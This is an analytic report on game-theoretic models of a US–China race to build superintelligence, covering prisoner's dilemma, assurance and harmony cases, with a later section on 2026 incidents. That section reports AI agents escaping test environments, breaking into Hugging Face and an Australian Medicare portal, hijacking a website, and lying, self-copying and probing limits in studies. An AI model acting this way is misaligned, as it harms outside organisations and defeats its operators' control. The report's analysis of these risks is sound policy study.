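Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities set by chance between 0 and 2, on a scale where abandoning all precautions gives a team a head start of 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42%, because the frontrunner knows when its rival is close behind. Openness is not always more dangerous, though. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own. The safest case, in which neither team knows any capability, would be hard for two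 governments with intelligence services to arrange.

Adding competitors increases the danger in this example. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster is 60% if no team knows its own or any other team's capability, and about 67% in the other two cases. The report finds exceptions when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than cutting corners. The winner among many teams is then likely to be a strong one, which has less reason to take risks.

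*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an economics paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, reaches a similar conclusion about companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, which makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. The paper also identifies a critical market size above which companies race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Shulman's series of small steps could end this way.

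### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the argument directly to states in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND meant to help officials compare strategies. In their model, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. Accelerating means moving resources away from reducing risk, so the cautious option is again careful development.

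Four numbers determine the payoffs. The first country to develop AGI gets A, and the other gets B, its benefit from using AGI once it exists. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm c, which covers loss of control, non-experts misusing AI to create weapons, and war between great powers. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance of being first is x, which is below 50%.

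Consider a country that expects its rival to be cautious. Accelerating raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. It also makes both countries pay c. Accelerating is therefore the better choice if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival accelerates, a country that also accelerates raises its chance of being first from x to 0.5. It again gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), but this time without any further loss, because the rival's choice already imposes c on both countries. Accelerating is therefore always the better choice against a rival that accelerates.

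With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The table gives one country's payoffs for three values of c.

| Shared cost (c) | Both cautious | Accelerates alone | Cautious alone | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 | Assurance game |
| 100 | 6 | −92.4 | −95.6 | −94 | Assurance game |

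When c is 1, each country ends up with 5, though both could have had 6. Abraham and colleagues call the game at c = 3 a coordination game, but its payoffs are ordered as in an assurance game.

Making the disaster worse never turns this game into harmony. Even if c is 100, a country whose rival accelerates gets −94 by accelerating and −95.6 by staying cautious, so it is still 1.6 better off accelerating. Fear of AGI can make a country willing to join a slowdown, but not to slow down alone.

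### Where the RAND result comes from

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral, but one of its assumptions rules out the case for unilateral caution. Both countries incur the cost c whenever either accelerates, so a country that stays cautious and develops AGI first still incurs all of c if its rival accelerated. This is hard to reconcile with the report's own statement that the baseline pace produces a less risky kind of AGI. The assumption makes more sense for dangers that arise during the race, such as a war between the two countries, but the report treats c as arising only with AGI.

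The result changes if the countries lose c only when an accelerating country finishes first. With the same numbers, a country facing an accelerating rival always loses c if it also accelerates, but only 70% of the time if it stays cautious. Caution then avoids an average loss of 0.3c but gives up 1.6, so it is the better choice once c is above 5.3. Against a cautious rival, caution is the better choice once c is above 2.3. The model now gives a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 2.3, an assurance game up to 5.3 and harmony above that, the same order as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* So whether caution can ever be the better choice against an accelerating rival depends on whether a cautious country that finishes first is safe.

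The appendix to the RAND report does describe a game in which caution is the only equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues say this game requires x to be above 0.5, meaning that the cautious country is more likely to be first, and that this typically requires B to be larger than A. In fact, only one of these conditions can hold in such a game. If both did, (0.5 − x)(A − B) would again be positive, and accelerating would be the better choice against an accelerating rival. If just one holds, the expression is negative, and caution is better whatever the rival does.

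Either condition is possible, and Abraham and colleagues list both among their eleven limitations. B could be larger than A if a latecomer benefited enough from the first country's efforts. x could be above 0.5 if haste caused accidents that turned the public against AI and stalled the hasty country's work. Abraham and colleagues also note that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one, in which case a country's own caution would reduce the danger even while its rival raced.

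The model also leaves out several possible differences between the two countries. One may gain more from being first, or be better at pushing the risks onto others. The model gives both governments identical beliefs, but they may have private information or judge the same evidence differently. It combines the benefits of developing AGI with those of spreading it through the economy, although the United States may care more about developing the most advanced models and China more about using them widely.

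The remaining limitations concern the form of the game. The size of the disaster might depend on the size of the prize. AGI might never arrive, or might become more likely as research accumulates. Governments might act in turn, so that one could respond to the other. The real race also includes companies and other states. Abraham and colleagues analyse one extension, in which the countries choose repeatedly and earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Joint caution can be easier to sustain in that version.

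### What an agreement would have to do

The RAND example can be used to calculate how large a penalty an agreement needs. When c is 1, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gets 6.6, compared with 6 for joint caution. A penalty of more than 0.6 for accelerating would remove that advantage, but each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to accelerate despite the penalty. The penalty has to be larger than 1.6 to make caution the better choice whatever the other country does.

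When c is 3, reassurance without penalties can be enough. Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend ways for the United States and China to share information and verify each other's commitments, citing nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of mutual restraint between rivals. Penalties need verification too, since a country can punish cheating only if it can detect it.

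## The case that each state will hold back if it trusts the other to

In the RAND model, a large enough shared harm turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Some writers think the AI race is already an assurance game. They agree with advocates of unilateral caution that not building superintelligence is in a state's own interest, but they think this is true only if its rival also holds back.

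The idea that racing might be bad for the racer goes back to essays by Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the technology's risks. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she wrote that people have no economic incentive to build an AI that would harm them far more than it helped them, though they might build one by mistake. She also pointed out that people all over the world avoid eating sand without any enforcement, because almost everyone knows it would do them no good.

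Grace added in a Time essay, *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), that one side can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint and be less careful about it.

These examples describe different games. Eating sand is a harmony game, since nobody has a reason to start because a neighbour does. On the ice, whether to run when Bob runs depends on how much a second runner adds to the danger and how bad it is to arrive late. Grace listed both as open questions and thought that moving slowly could be the best choice even for one party acting alone. Most people who later modelled her point kept only the weaker claim that caution is best if others are cautious too.

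### How the reasons for racing become reasons for fear

Katzke and Futerman start from assumptions that advocates of racing already accept, namely that the first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power, and that states are well-informed, rational and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should fear a race because it could bring war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home.

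War is a danger because an American ASI might disable China's nuclear deterrent. That would give China a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the system was finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. In a simulation game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid this danger. China might not realise what ASI could do, but then America would have no race to win. America might keep its project secret, but it would be enormous, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

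The argument is weakest when the rival has not yet started racing. A government may race now because it expects its rival to start later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a similar situation, in which the Trump administration is determined to win a race that China does not yet appear intent on running. A rival could also turn to sabotage, which could slow a racing state with less risk of war than an attack that might bring nuclear retaliation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that both sides end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. If a state gains from sabotage even when its rival cooperates, trust will not prevent it.

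The political scientist James Fearon, whom *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, doubts that ASI could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If he is right, the danger of war shrinks, but so does the reason to race, so Katzke and Futerman's argument still holds. It would fail only if states had a real reason to race and racing did not risk war.

That might happen with loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the military assumption holds, an escape would be both worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system that could overwhelm every army could also overwhelm its builder's. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Developers would then have little time to adapt their methods of control. The claim about severity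 is true almost by definition, but the argument about likelihood shows only that the risk is higher than it would be with slow progress. They take no position on how high it is.

The last danger they describe is that the few people who controlled an ASI would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. A coup would be far easier, and democracy would depend on those few people's goodwill. This is a strong reason for American citizens to oppose a race, but a weaker one for whoever makes the decision, since a leader who expects to control the system may count that power as a gain. It also does little to deter an undemocratic government, and an assurance game requires both governments to prefer joint restraint.

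If survival is all that matters, however, war and loss of control are enough to produce the game. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI and considers domination by a rival as bad as extinction. Leaving war aside, its chance of surviving as an independent state is 100% if nobody builds, 90% if it builds alone, 45% if both build and each is equally likely to finish first, and zero if only its rival builds. It therefore prefers to hold back if its rival holds back and to build if its rival builds. The officials in Katzke and Futerman's own example, who built because they saw a 20% chance of a Chinese ASI, were in this game but did not trust China enough to hold back.

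The calculation also shows why Katzke and Futerman cannot support unilateral caution. They consider coming second as bad as extinction, so a state that holds back when its rival is certain to build is sure to get the worst outcome.

### Whether governments know what they are playing

Katzke and Futerman's argument works only if governments understand the danger as well as the prize. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post that defends the prisoner's dilemma, argues that the dilemma requires only that leaders believe in the prize. Overfishing visibly destroys the catch, so even cheats eventually see a reason to stop. An AI race gives no such warning, because a lead doesn't wear out and one side can't see the other's safety failures. But the post concedes that the game moves towards an assurance game if racers expect to lose control of what they build, so it disagrees with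 Katzke and Futerman mostly about what leaders believe.

The evidence on whether leaders take the danger seriously is mixed. The heads of several leading AI companies have said that an AI takeover is a real concern, and Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. In a speech, Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. But the companies are still building AI, and Trump has dismissed the warnings.

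In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace answers the point about conduct by arguing that people can race to build AI even when racing is bad for them. If champions play chess at an event where all the prizes are for draughts, their play doesn't make it a chess tournament. Grace compares the AI race to cities competing to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing what is inside. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers the payoffs from the behaviour. It is less helpful to Katzke and Futerman, because their model assumes informed, rational states, not governments that misread their own interests. Such governments would need evidence about the danger before reassurance about a rival could help.

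### Where the temptation to build disappears

Katzke and Futerman assume that states want only to survive, and so value winning only for the safety it brings. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen credits Grace with the general point and treats winning as valuable in itself.

Papenhausen starts with a model of nuclear weapons. A state loses 1 by building them and can then take 2 from a rival that has none. Its payoff is therefore 1 if it builds alone, 0 if neither state builds, −1 if both build and −2 if only its rival builds, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Papenhausen's model of AI adds the possibility that the weapon destroys everyone, including its owner.

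If neither state builds ASI, both get 0. If one builds, then with probability 1 − p it keeps control, and it gains W while its rival loses W. With probability p it loses control, and both states lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first system matters. The table gives one state's payoffs with W = 1.

| Outcome | Payoff | p = 5%, D = 9 | p = 20%, D = 9 | p = 5%, D = 99 |
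|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1 − p)W − pD | 0.5 | −1 | −4 |
| Both build | −pD | −0.45 | −1.8 | −4.95 |
| It holds back alone | −(1 − p)W − pD | −1.4 | −2.6 | −5.9 |
| Game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Assurance game |

When both build, the even chances of W and −W cancel out, which leaves only the risk of disaster.

If the rival holds back, the break-even rule for a state with no rival applies, so building is worthwhile only if p is below W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that limit and an assurance game above it. In the table, the limit is 10% when D is 9 and 1% when D is 99.

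If the rival builds, the state's expected payoff is −pD from building and −(1 − p)W − pD from holding back. Building is better by (1 − p)W, which is positive for every p below 1. The rival's project already exposes the state to the whole risk p, so holding back removes none of the danger and gives up an even chance of winning. The difference shrinks as p rises. When p is 90% and D = 9, it is 0.1, while the expected loss from either choice is more than 8, so a government might hold back for some minor reason outside the model.

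This result depends on the risk being the same whether one state builds or two. Katzke and Futerman say that a race raises the risk because it draws effort away from safety. If a lone builder runs a 15% risk but haste raises the winner's risk to 30% in a race, then with W = 1 and D = 9, joining the race is worth −2.7 and holding back alone is worth −2.2. So if haste raises the risk enough, their claim supports holding back even without trust. Holding back can also be better without trust if the loser's system could cause a disaster too.

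### The fear of losing and the hope of winning

Papenhausen was answering Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence is not a model for AI. A state can build a nuclear weapon without using it, but building an ASI and using it are the same act, and a state that has held back cannot retaliate. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly concludes that trust cannot stop the race if governments consider the loss of sovereignty worse than shared destruction.

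The fear of losing does not by itself create a prisoner's dilemma, however. When its rival holds back, a state cannot lose the race, so the harm from losing affects neither its payoff from racing nor its payoff from holding back. A greater harm from losing does make misplaced trust more dangerous. With p at 20% and D at 9, a state that loses 20 from a rival's victory, instead of the 1 in the original model, must be about 89% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, up from 44%.

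The value of winning matters more. If winning is nine times as good as disaster is bad, the race becomes an assurance game only when the risk of disaster reaches 90%, so it is a prisoner's dilemma at almost any risk that researchers consider plausible. A reader of Papenhausen's post suggested that leaders might value winning this highly for personal reasons, because an early superintelligence could spare them from ageing and death. Papenhausen replied that government officials don't yet consider this, though company heads might. The reader answered that officials will start believing in life extension at about the time they start believing in extinction, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously. That seems right, so Papenhausen's reply is not very reassuring.

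A better reply is that W should measure what a state gains over waiting. Papenhausen's model gives joint restraint a value of zero, as if nobody would ever build. If a pause is temporary, much of the benefit of building may still be available afterwards. With W = 9 and D = 1, the limit on p is 90%. But if careful development after a joint pause would still be worth 8, building now is better than waiting only if 9(1 − p) − p is above 8, which lowers the limit to 10%.

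This works for medical cures and economic growth, which both countries can enjoy later, but not for dominance, which only one of them can have. It also doesn't help a leader who expects to die before the pause ends, a concern Grace had noticed among people who work on AI risk.

A temporary pause can also restore the incentive to build, a problem the one-time game leaves out. Suppose that safety research during the pause cuts p from 20% to 5%, with D = 9. The value of building alone rises from −1 to 0.5, so the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Papenhausen quotes, thought that any arms control around superintelligence would be unstable because the incentive to break out would be too strong. His objection is strongest at the end of a successful pause, when both governments believe they can control what they build. Trust might be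 enough to start the pause, but ending it safely would require penalties or a way to share the prize.

### Reassurance in place of enforcement

An agreement needs to accomplish less in an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman reject proposals to enforce a ban on ASI by bombing illegal data centres, because a state that trusted its rival would have no reason to cheat. They also doubt that any realistic penalty could change a state's choice when its survival is at stake. Inspections would only have to make each side confident enough that the other was complying, not certain of it. They even suggest that two states might need to do little more than show each other that they are reliably rational.

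*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, examines this idea with two companies in place of states. As each company advances its technology, it raises the chance of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. If each could see immediately when the other stopped, and both knew that the other was rational, they would not race forever. If the companies have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they have moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, as in Katzke and Futerman's game.

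Fudenberg and Koh explain that, at moderate levels of trust, more transparency can eliminate the equilibrium in which both companies stop early, in passages that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter on AI research. Each company would prefer to stop second, after seeing the other stop, and faster detection reduces the downside of waiting. The equilibrium returns only when detection is fast enough to make stopping self-enforcing.

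States also have reason to be wary of monitoring because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman found that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman, who cite this research, argue that an ASI project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, so inspectors could check it without seeing much else. But the agreement they propose would cover the most advanced general-purpose systems, which companies also sell to the public. They acknowledge that ASI projects would be harder to tell apart from civilian AI if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

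## Whose AI puts the state in danger: its own, its rival's or both

Even writers who put their hopes in trust expect a state to build if it knows that its rival will. In the simple model of the previous section, when the rival builds, building is better than holding back by (1 − p)W, however terrible the disaster. This result depends on the assumptions that both states' systems carry the same risk and that only the system that finishes first can cause a catastrophe. If either assumption is wrong, a state may do better to hold back whatever its rival does. The algebra below is this report's own extension of the published model. As in that model, holding back means not building at all.

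### When only the winner's system matters

Let q be the risk of the rival's system, with p, W and D as before. If the state holds back while its rival builds, the rival's system comes first, and the state can expect

−(1 − q)W − qD

If the state builds as well, each side has an even chance of finishing first. Half the time the rival wins anyway, and the state faces the prospect above. The other half, the state's own system comes first, which is worth (1 − p)W − pD. Holding back is therefore better only if the state would rather see its rival's system come first than its own. That condition simplifies to

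(p − q)D > (2 − p − q)W

The left side is the extra danger of the state's own system. The right side is what the state loses if the rival wins, counting both the victory it gives up and the defeat it suffers. The odds of finishing first cancel out, so the rule is the same whether the state is ahead or behind, as long as it has some chance of winning.

When a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the state should hold back if p is above 0.2 + 0.8q. The table also gives the limits for a disaster 99 times as bad.

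| Rival-system risk (q) | Hold back if p is above (D = 9W) | Hold back if p is above (D = 99W) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 28% | 12% |
| 20% | 36% | 22% |
| 50% | 60% | 51% |

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), a state with no rival would refuse to build at any risk above 10%. If it has a rival whose AI is perfectly safe, that limit doubles to 20%, because not building would mean defeat as well as losing the prize. A riskier rival raises the limit further. A state that fears disaster more has a lower limit, but never one below q, the risk from the rival's AI.

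If the two risks are equal, the left side of the rule is zero and the right side is positive, so the state should build at any risk below 100%. This puts Shulman's argument about increments into symbols, with p − q as the increment.

The rule also means that the two states can't both have a reason to hold back unconditionally, since each would need the more dangerous system. Both may still hold back without an agreement. Suppose D = 9W, the state's own risk is 35% and its rival's is 15%. The state's limit is 32%, so it holds back whatever the rival does. The rival can work this out, and because its own 15% risk is above the 10% limit for a state building alone, it holds back too. If the rival's risk were only 5%, the rival would build. The cautious state would then expect −1.4W, which is still better than the −1.95W it would expect from racing.

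Few governments are likely to conclude from this rule that they should be cautious. A government would have to believe its own AI is much more dangerous than its rival's, and Shulman observed that leaders tend to believe the reverse.

### When the loser's system can also cause a disaster

The loser of the race may still finish its own system, and that system may escape even though the winner kept control. Suppose both states' systems have the same risk p, and let kp be the chance that the loser's system causes a disaster when the winner's has not. If k is 0, only the winner's system is dangerous, and if k is 1, the loser's system is just as dangerous and the risk is purely additive.

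If both states build, the chance of disaster rises from p to p + (1 − p)kp. The even chances of winning and losing cancel, so each state expects −[p + (1 − p)kp]D. A state that holds back against a builder still expects −(1 − p)W − pD. Holding back therefore avoids an extra risk that costs (1 − p)kpD on average, and gives up (1 − p)W. Both terms contain 1 − p because the prize and the loser's system matter only if the winner has kept control. Dividing it out leaves a simple rule, which is that holding back against a builder is better if

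p > W/(kD)

This limit is always higher than W/(W + D), the limit when the rival holds back. A state above the higher limit therefore does better to hold back whatever its rival does, and if both states are above it, the game is harmony. The table shows the results for D = 9W.

| Danger of the loser's system (k) | Chance of disaster if both build at p = 20% | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Harmony |
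|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | p below 10% | 10% to 11% | above 11% |
| 0.5 | 28% | p below 10% | 10% to 22% | above 22% |
| 0.1 | 22% | p below 10% | above 10% | never |

At a risk of 20%, a state should hold back whatever its rival does if k is 1, but if k is 0.5 it should do so only if it trusts its rival to hold back too. Trust hardly matters when k is 1 because the middle column of games nearly disappears. With D = 99W, harmony begins at a risk of 1% for k = 1 and about 10% for k = 0.1, so a government that fears disaster enough can have reason to stop alone even if the loser's system adds little to the danger.

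If k is 1 and the two risks differ, the rule is p > W/D, and the rival's risk doesn't affect the decision. A state can't remove the danger from its rival's system by building its own, so it has only its own danger to weigh against the prize. Suppose that D = 9W for the American officials described earlier, who saw a 10% risk in their own system and a 20% risk from China. If only the winner's system matters, they should keep building until their own risk reaches 36%. If the risks add up, they should stop at 11%, just above their current estimate.

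The number k combines several uncertainties, including whether the loser carries on and whether the winner's AI can contain a system that escapes later. If the loser has an 80% chance of carrying on and the winner's AI has a 50% chance of failing to contain the loser's system, k is 0.4 and the limit is 28%.

The two systems might also fail for the same reason. If each has a 20% risk of escaping and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one escapes is 36%. If instead the 20% is the chance that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the systems either both escape or both stay under control, and the total risk is 20% however many states build one. In that case k is 0 even though the loser's system is as dangerous as the winner's. The case for unilateral caution is therefore stronger if loss of control results from each developer's own mistakes than if it results from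 ignorance that all developers share.

The same change alters the RAND model, in which both countries lose c once if either accelerates. If each accelerating country instead adds its own c, both countries lose 2c when both accelerate. Accelerating then takes an extra c from a country's payoff whatever the rival does, while the gain in the earlier example is 1.6. With c = 3, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 1.4 by staying cautious and 0 by accelerating, whereas accelerating would have given it 3 in the original model. The assurance game no longer occurs, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 1.6 and harmony when it is above. If the second country to accelerate adds only part of c, that part must exceed 1.6 for caution to be the better response to an accelerating rival, which at c = 3 means a little over half of c.

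This version departs from Abraham and colleagues' assumption that exactly one country develops AGI. Either the loser must also develop AGI, or the extra harm must come from the work that precedes it.

### Whether a controlled AI could prevent later disasters

Winner-only risk is a reasonable assumption if the first superintelligence under human control could stop all other projects or defend the world against their failures. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that America should race partly for this reason. He thought that with a healthy lead, it could spend time on safety and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

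*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that this would work. America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime or disarm China and overthrow its government without intolerable losses. It would also have to care enough about safety to use its position that way. The paper cites analysts who expect espionage to keep any lead short. It adds that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so a winner would have to keep preventing disasters everywhere, indefinitely. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at AGI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The winner's own system might not stay under control either, because an AI that does what its designers want today might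 change if it has to compete with powerful systems that don't.

Nobody has built this technology, and a superintelligence might find ways to contain its rivals that nobody has thought of. But an AI strong enough to stop every other project would also give its owner enormous power, so k would be small and W large, and both favour racing. An AI too weak to stop a rival's project would give its owner a smaller advantage, so k would be large and W smaller, and both favour restraint. If k is 1 and the prize is only half as valuable, so that D = 18W, a state should hold back unconditionally at any risk above 6%. The case for trust is strongest when victory is decisive and the loser is still dangerous, but that combination is hard to get, except perhaps for a short time after the first system appears.

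The winner might also reduce later risks without force, by sharing what it knows about control. No state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, as the paper points out, and during the Cold War America shared a technology that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. If the loser adopted the winner's methods, k would fall. But this is a weak reason to race, because a state that solved the control problem could share the solution without building superintelligence first.

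### Where the harm fell in 2026

The case for unilateral caution also assumes that a state is harmed when its own AI escapes. Several incidents in 2026 give some evidence of who is harmed when an AI system acts outside its operators' authority. They count as loss of control in a limited sense, because the operators regained control in most of them, though sometimes only after weeks without noticing anything wrong.

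The largest incident took place in July. During an internal cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, an unreleased research prototype carried out most of the activity. The agents reached dozens of servers and some private data, although OpenAI said they did not affect customer data or the running of the service. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents three days later.

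The developer was harmed too. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure to the same agents. Harm of this kind gives a developer a selfish reason to be careful.

In other cases, outsiders bore nearly all the harm. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists two sets of test breaches, one involving Anthropic's Claude models between April and July and one involving a Google Gemini model in May. In each set, mistakes in setting up the test environment gave the models internet access, and they entered the systems of three real organisations.

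The clearest case of harm to a foreign state came on 19 June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public information. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages released by the Australian government. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing earlier runs, but did not notify Services Australia, the agency in charge, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its first responses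 "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported.

Restraint in Australia's own AI industry could not have prevented this breach. A state that builds no advanced AI faces loss-of-control danger only from other countries' systems.

In September, Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reported a warning from China's Ministry of State Security about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' website in May and June and used it to exchange more than 10,000 messages. The ministry has an obvious interest in publicising American failures, so the warning is little evidence of how much danger it sees in Chinese systems.

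A government that counts only part of the harm its AI causes will take more risk. With k = 1 and D = 9W, a state that counts all the harm from its own system's disaster should hold back at any risk above 11%. If half the harm falls on other countries and the state ignores that half, the limit rises to 22%. If it counts only a tenth, it will never hold back alone. The same happens in the revised RAND model. At c = 3, a country that counts only half the harm it adds loses 1.5 by accelerating and gains 1.6, so it accelerates.

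In the opposite case, all the harm stays within the builder's borders. A rival's disaster then does the state no harm and saves it from defeat, so a reckless rival is no longer a reason to race. Even if only the winner's system matters, the state should hold back against a rival that builds once p is above 0.2 − 0.1q. If the rival's risk is 50%, that limit is 15%, compared with 60% when every disaster is shared.

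A catastrophe on the scale these models assume would cross borders. A state could not confine human extinction to its neighbours, and could not protect itself from a foreign AI by having none of its own. An escaped system could also reach its builder's enemies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagined an AI sending copies of itself to foreign governments with little to lose and offering to help them dominate the world. Discounting foreign harm is a more serious problem for medium-sized disasters, which could cost other countries billions while leaving the builder's government in power and its company in business.

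### Whether the rival's systems are as dangerous

American companies account for most of the known incidents, which might suggest that America's own AI is the main danger to it. The evidence from China is thinner but points to the same kinds of misbehaviour. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, August 2026) reported that an American company, Frontier Security, had found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a British government environment for cybersecurity tests.

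Baptista and Chen's *Chinas AI agents can lie and scheme* describes a wider Reuters review of more than 200 documents. The review found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. In one study, agents trying to win a simulated business contract lied about their abilities, and lied again when researchers told them to try once more. Most of the cases were experiments, many designed to provoke failures. The review found no evidence that such agents had escaped to the open internet on their own or avoided being shut down. This is consistent with the Kimi K3 report if the model left its test environment without escaping to the open internet.

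In October, Tencent appears to have become the first large Chinese company to acknowledge an incident involving its own AI agents. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reported that the company's agents had tried to collect information from a rival's map service without authorisation, including which entrances people use at parks and zoos. Researchers counted 2,818 attempts, most of which failed. Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other developers' models and that its own Hunyuan models were not involved.

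The milder Chinese record may partly reflect weaker models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the Chinese incidents were the same warning signs American laboratories were seeing, but in less capable systems. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might have to advance further before they saw such incidents. The record may also be incomplete. Chinese companies face less public scrutiny than American ones, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned that incidents in China might go unreported.

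In the models, q is the risk of the rival's advanced AI at the time the rival builds it. Today's Chinese systems are little evidence of that risk, and neither Mallen's remark nor Xu's gives a reason to expect that future Chinese systems will be much safer than American ones. The best guess is that p and q are close together. If only the winner's system matters, equal risks cancel and each state should build if its rival does, which weakens the case for unilateral caution. If the risks add up, a rival's system that is as dangerous as one's own changes nothing, and each state should still hold back once its own risk is high enough. So even if China's AI is dangerous too, whether America should race depends mainly on k.

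k also depends on how similar the two countries' systems are. If American and Chinese models misbehave in the same ways because developers everywhere use similar training methods, their failures may have a common cause, and the loser's system would add less danger than its risk alone suggests.

An AI's nationality is also less clear than it is in the theoretical models. Moonshot makes Kimi K3 openly available to developers. The agents in the Reuters review ran on Chinese models, but not all of them belonged to Chinese developers or operators. A government that stopped its own companies from building advanced AI could still have foreign models running, and misbehaving, on computers in its territory.

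### From small incidents to catastrophe

None of these events gives a value for p. OpenAI found the Australian breach in a review covering billions of test and training runs. Dividing the handful of known incidents by that number would give a tiny rate, but governments need to know the chance that a much more capable system will escape permanently, and no number of uneventful runs by weaker systems can establish that.

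The causes may not apply to stronger systems either. The Anthropic and Google breaches began with errors in setting up tests, which companies can correct. OpenAI described what its agents did in July as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. A future system might get around a well-built test environment or pursue power for its own ends, but these incidents don't show that one will.

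Amodei drew a more alarming conclusion in a September essay. He warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that misbehaved in a similar way could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by someone with unusual access to unreleased systems, and it runs into 2027. Even if it came true, a loss of that size would be far smaller than the disasters in the models, whose harm is many times the benefit of victory.

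People can also mistake ordinary failures for loss of control. When computer failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. Investigators and the companies traced failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, and reported nothing linking them to an attack. A government that used events like these to estimate its own risk of losing control would be counting ordinary breakdowns.

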